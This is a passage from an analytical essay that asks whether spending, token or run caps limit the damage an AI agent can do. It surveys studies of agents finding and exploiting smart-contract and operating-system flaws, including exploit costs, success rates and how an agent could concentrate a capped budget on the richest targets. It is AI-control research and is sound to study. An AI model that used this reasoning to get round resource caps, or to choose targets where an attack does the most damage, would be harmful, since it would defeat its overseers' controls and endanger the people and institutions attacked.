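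The same study has a more encouraging result for supporters of caps. The strongest human contestants in its programming competitions kept improving for days, at an increasing rate, and overtook the agents. So the agents' progress seems to level off while better solutions are still possible, which makes a very large budget less dangerous on such problems than its size suggests. These were optimisation puzzles with clear scores, though, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of search.

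### Caps set in money

An operator who caps spending instead of tokens also has to deal with the fact that the price of a given level of ability keeps changing. AISI's average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the $1,000 that an operator might give a trading program would pay for about a hundred average runs.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices for running models on standard tests from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year on tests of science and mathematics. For software engineering, the central estimate was similar but too uncertain to rule out no change. Meanwhile, the price of running the best model available on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best results came from larger models that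 reason at greater length.

The abilities agents have today keep getting cheaper to use, so a fixed spending cap quickly becomes less of a limit on them. But the newest results take ever more money, so the cap still keeps an agent some distance behind the best models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures something narrower, the price per token of a model of given quality. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a wide margin of error, but didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger fall, which Zhu corrected after finding that a change of data source had inflated it. He also withdrew an estimate of how the price per completed task had changed, because the data couldn't establish it. The paper also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that matching a fixed level of performance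 has become roughly thirteen times cheaper each year since 2023. The two rates measure different things, so they needn't agree, but the gap between them is large.

| Rate of fall in the price of a given ability | A $100 job after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year (Zhu, per token) | $60 | $36 |
| 5 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $20 | $4 |
| 10 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | $10 | $1 |
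| 13 times a year (Epoch AI, as reported by Zhu) | $7.70 | $0.59 |

An operator could leave a dollar cap alone for a year or two without much loss of protection if Zhu's rate is right, but would need to cut it every few months if the higher estimates are. Counting tokens avoids this problem, as it does for energy caps, if the number of tokens a task takes stays steady. McFadyen and colleagues find that it is only partly steady, since newer models needed fewer tokens on four of the six kinds of task they examined. Most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more often.

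A dollar cap may also matter for some kinds of work and not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave DeepSeek v4 Flash a budget of $0.80 or $2.10 for each offensive hacking challenge, and the larger budget raised its success rate from 76% to 86%. On defensive investigations, where an agent searches security logs to reconstruct an incident, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The difference between the two results is partly an effect of the test, since many of the answers to the defensive questions are public and the models may have seen them.

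<!-- Left out: AISI's "Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios" (S9), and with it the seven models, the 10M-to-100M gain and the steps completed at 10M tokens that the brief asked for. The full paper's arXiv address was refused as "not to be used", and it is unclear whether that covers AISI's abstract page too; if it doesn't, those results belong in the first subsection. -->

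## Whether more damaging flaws cost more to find

A cap on search limits the size of an agent's effects only if larger effects take more searching to find. Suppose a flaw that allows a million-dollar theft takes a hundred times as much searching to find as one that allows a $10,000 theft. A cap can then exclude nearly all the large thefts while allowing some small ones. If both flaws take the same amount of searching, a cap makes the agent less likely to find anything, but it doesn't make the flaws the agent does find any less damaging. If the agent can see in advance where the large sums are, it can do all its searching there.

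Software flaws are a good test of which case applies, because several groups have published both what their agents spent and what they found.

### Contracts that anyone can value

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. It can hold and transfer money without anyone's approval, so a flaw can let a stranger take the money. Because the ledger is public, anyone can see how much a contract holds. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, by exploiting an error in how it rounded numbers.

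Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this openness to measure in dollars what agents could find. Their work was a joint project of MATS, a research training programme, and the fellowship programme of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In October 2025 they ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain so that nobody lost money. One pass over all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract, and found two flaws worth $3,694 in total.

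Each flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847, a profit of $109. This is roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz's argument predicts for a market with many searchers, and other people were searching. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. But two flaws are too few to establish a price, and the first would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available.

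The scan was affordable because the researchers had already discarded 99.97% of the contracts, using public records that cost almost nothing to check.

| Contracts remaining after each filter | Number | Cost of scanning them at $1.22 each |
|---|---|---|
| All contracts put on one blockchain in six months | 9,437,874 | $11.5 million |
| Those that follow the standard format for tokens | 73,542 | $90,000 |
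| Those traded in September | 39,000 | $48,000 |
| Those with verified public source code | 23,500 | $29,000 |
| Those with at least $1,000 available to trade | 2,849 | $3,476 |

The filters reduced the cost by a factor of about 3,300. That amounts to nearly 12 bits of searching, more than the roughly 10 bits the agent did for $3,476. This comparison overstates the filters' contribution if they discarded many contracts worth attacking, since the researchers scanned only those that remained. However, Xiao and colleagues call their filters simple and think an attacker could skip many more contracts.

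The last filter selects contracts by how much could be stolen from them, and an agent can select for this much more strongly. Suppose a cap limits an agent to $100, enough to examine 82 of the 2,849 contracts, and flaws are equally common in rich and poor contracts. Its chance of finding at least one of the two flaws is about 6% whichever 82 it examines, but its expected theft is larger if it examines the richest 82. The cap limits the agent's chance of success but doesn't stop it from choosing targets where success would do more damage.

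Rich contracts might be harder to break, which would restore some of the cap's protection. Xiao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 48 contracts that attackers had exploited since January 2025. The correlations between the loss and several measures of code complexity ranged from −0.02 to −0.10, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation between the loss and the time from a contract's release to the attack was 0.195, or −0.042 on logarithmic scales. One contract of below-average complexity lost $104 million, and another lost $9.6 million within about two and a half hours of its release. The researchers conclude that the loss depends mainly on how much money the contract holds.

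This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only 48 contracts, the true correlation with time could be as high as about 0.45. Complexity and time are also only proxies for search effort, and a direct test would compare losses with the tokens an agent used. Finally, the sample includes only contracts that somebody broke, so it leaves out any that hold a lot of money but have never been exploited. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which presents another test set of contract flaws, similarly cautions that widely used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to exploit.

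The values were also very uneven. Among contracts that attackers broke after the models' training data ended, three models together exploited 19, for a simulated $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, about $4.2 million, while the other 17 averaged about $22,000. This is the heavy tail that, as discussed earlier, makes expected impact hard to estimate. If a cap let the agent find only nine of the 19, chosen at random, the expected total would fall by about half, but the agent would still have a 74% chance of finding at least one of the two large flaws.

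An agent can also get more out of a flaw after finding it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flawed token, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 then looked for other places with the same weakness. The two runs would score the same if only the number of successes were counted.

Meanwhile, the median number of tokens used per successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, so the same token budget now yields about 3.4 times as many successes. (The caption to the researchers' chart gives a fall of 65.8% over just under six months.) The researchers estimated tokens from character counts and included only contracts that the models exploited, so the figure doesn't cover flaws that the models failed to exploit.

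*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a later test by Anthropic staff, used 12 contracts that attackers had broken since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 for a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's models have doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. I would not extrapolate that rate, because most of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few contracts that other models failed to break, and a different 12 contracts could give a very different rate.

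### A thousand runs on one operating system

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report larger and costlier searches in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's researchers ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and lets a remote attacker crash a machine. The run that found it cost under $50. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

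Opponents of caps might quote the $50 and supporters the $20,000. Carlini and colleagues write that the smaller number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. The runs averaged less than $20 each. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, an agent with $50 can afford two or three runs and has about a 0.25% chance of finding it. To have a 63% chance, it needs the full thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total.

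Even the $20,000 figure is uncertain because it is based on one success. If the runs were identical independent tries, one success in a thousand would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000, so the expected cost of finding the flaw could be anywhere from about $4,000 to $800,000.

Anthropic's other tests provide better evidence for a cap. The researchers regularly run their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grade the worst result on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Mythos Preview reached the lowest two steps 595 times and the top step ten times. That is about 12 runs for each minor result and 700 for each complete takeover, or roughly 60 times as many.

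The number of runs needed depends heavily on the model, however. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, reached the third step once in the same number of runs and never got further. An operator who had tested only Opus 4.6 might have concluded that a cap of 7,000 runs was safe, but Mythos Preview has about a 63% chance of a complete takeover in 700 runs.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar jump with fixed budgets. In one test, each model had two hours per task to turn a known flaw into control of a program. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Another test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview gained full control in the standard set-up, on 21 of them. Within these budgets, whether a model achieved minor or severe effects depended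 more on its skill than on the resources it used.

But these grades measure control over one program, not damage in the world. A crash in a program that hospitals depend on can do more harm than complete control of one that nobody uses. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outsiders rated 27 of Mythos Preview's published findings. The model had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. In one case the attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. Severity depends on how people deploy the software, which is hard to learn from source code alone.

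This helps the case for caps somewhat. An agent looking for the most damaging flaw in ordinary software can't look up how much a flaw is worth on a public ledger, and may use much of its budget on flaws that matter less than it thinks. But the sample is small, and professional reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's ratings in 89% of 198 earlier reports.

The cost figures also come from the model's developer, whose own staff ran the tests. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic restricted access to the model to roughly 50 organisations, so few outsiders could repeat the tests. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote, so they withheld the details. Help Net Security reports that by late May outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 1,726. The 1,900 were probably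 not a random sample.

The programmer Simon Willison found the fix for the OpenBSD flaw in the project's own list of corrections, which independently confirms that the flaw was real. The list labels it a reliability fix, a more modest description than Carlini and colleagues' warning that such attacks could bring down corporate networks.

A harsher critique, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, argues that another celebrated find was not a discovery, because the model's training data included a 2007 repair of the same faulty code in another project that had inherited it. If so, the find is little evidence of the resources needed to discover something new. It would still worry an operator, because the agent used few resources to get a powerful result from someone else's work of 19 years earlier.

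Two more published costs show how much the starting point matters. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and the flaw it describes in most detail would be hard to turn into an attack. Help Net Security reports that the model turned a known flaw in the Linux operating system into full control of a machine for under $2,000. This more damaging result cost less because somebody had already found the flaw.

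### What a hint is worth

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much a starting point helps. Its test set contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the agent has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. At level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash, and level 3 adds the repair.

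In 2025, an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and about 9%, more than two and a half times as many, at level 1, which adds a description. The median description is 24 words long, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code. The agent did much better again with the extra information at levels 2 and 3.

At level 1, the best single model scored 17.9% at first, and Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. depthfirst, a security company that thinks the test has outlived its usefulness, reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90%. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that 22.4% of the tasks have inconsistent materials, such as a description that fits a different flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% in their run, but only 78.8% when they required it to trigger the flaw the task was about.

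Developers seldom publish level 0 scores, which would be better evidence about search. The closest recent figures come from *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), in which Lu and Chen gave agents ten CyberGym tasks without descriptions but told them where to enter the program and roughly what input it accepts.

| Agent and model | Tasks with any crash | Tasks with a crash that the repair prevents | Cost of all ten tasks |
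|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | $8.58 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 8 | 5 | $21.43 |
| EnIGMA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 5 | $21.06 |
| Cybench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | $49.34 |

OpenCode spent about $0.86 on average for each crash it found, while Cybench, using the same model, spent about $9.87. The software around the model therefore changed the cost per crash more than elevenfold. The agent that spent the most did worst. Across all 200 runs in the study, agents used 60.4% of their tokens locating and understanding the relevant code and working out how to trigger a flaw, so most of the cost was search in the sense used here.

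These results suggest, when compared with GPT-4.1's 3.5%, that better agents depend much less on the hint. The comparison is loose because Lu and Chen ran each agent once on only ten tasks and gave it some help that level 0 doesn't include.

Hints still make a large difference elsewhere. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) recount in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that a hint raised an agent's score for exploiting contracts on EVMBench from 65.2% to 95.7%. They then tested agents on 22 real attacks from after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed an attack in 110 attempts without hints. A cap on searching for flaws would have added little protection in that test, because the agents found many flaws they couldn't use. That result dates from March 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 out of 12 contracts from a different set, with eight tries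 at each, which suggests that agents were already becoming better at using flaws.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find a flaw, prove it and repair it. The agents were good at repairs but had difficulty finding and proving flaws. The median project had 613,227 lines of code, and the median repair changed seven of them.

The price of a given amount of searching also varies widely between models. On flaw-reproduction tasks, the testing company Vals AI lists GLM 5.3 Flash at 67.86% for $0.28 per test and Grok 4.6 at 67.68% for $4.07. ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work* reports that the most expensive way to run the same 54 targets cost about a hundred times as much as the cheapest. The strongest models also keep improving. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, against 34 for GPT-5.6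 Sol. A dollar cap that keeps one agent from finding a flaw may therefore allow dozens of attempts by another.

### Searches without a quick answer

Software is unusually well suited to an agent's search for flaws. Some developer tools stop a program and report the error as soon as it misuses memory, so the agent learns at once whether an idea worked. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. The agent can also practise on a private copy of the program, where a failed attempt costs a few cents and alerts nobody. Smart contracts are better still, because the simulation reproduces the real blockchain's behaviour and reports the profit from an attack.

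Even within software, agents perform worse when the feedback is weaker. OpenAI found that agents did best at draining a contract's funds, where they could keep trying until the money moved, and worse at listing all of a contract's flaws, where they sometimes stopped after finding one. More thinking doesn't reliably make up for weak feedback. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's success rate at exploiting contracts was 8 percentage points higher at its low reasoning setting than at its highest.

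An agent that wants to mislead a regulator or start a bank run has no copy of the regulator or the depositors to test on. Each real attempt takes time, gives an ambiguous answer and may warn the target. A test in these domains therefore probably costs far more than the $1.22 for a contract scan, and a cap on time or messages should restrain the agent more than we would expect from the software figures. Practicing on simulated people might cost less, but the agent would still have to find out whether the real ones react the same way.

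The other half of the smart-contract result probably does apply outside smart contracts. An agent can find out who runs a central bank, or which supplier serves the most hospitals, about as easily as it can read a contract's balance. It can then focus a small search budget on the targets where success would matter most, which also have the most reason to protect themselves.
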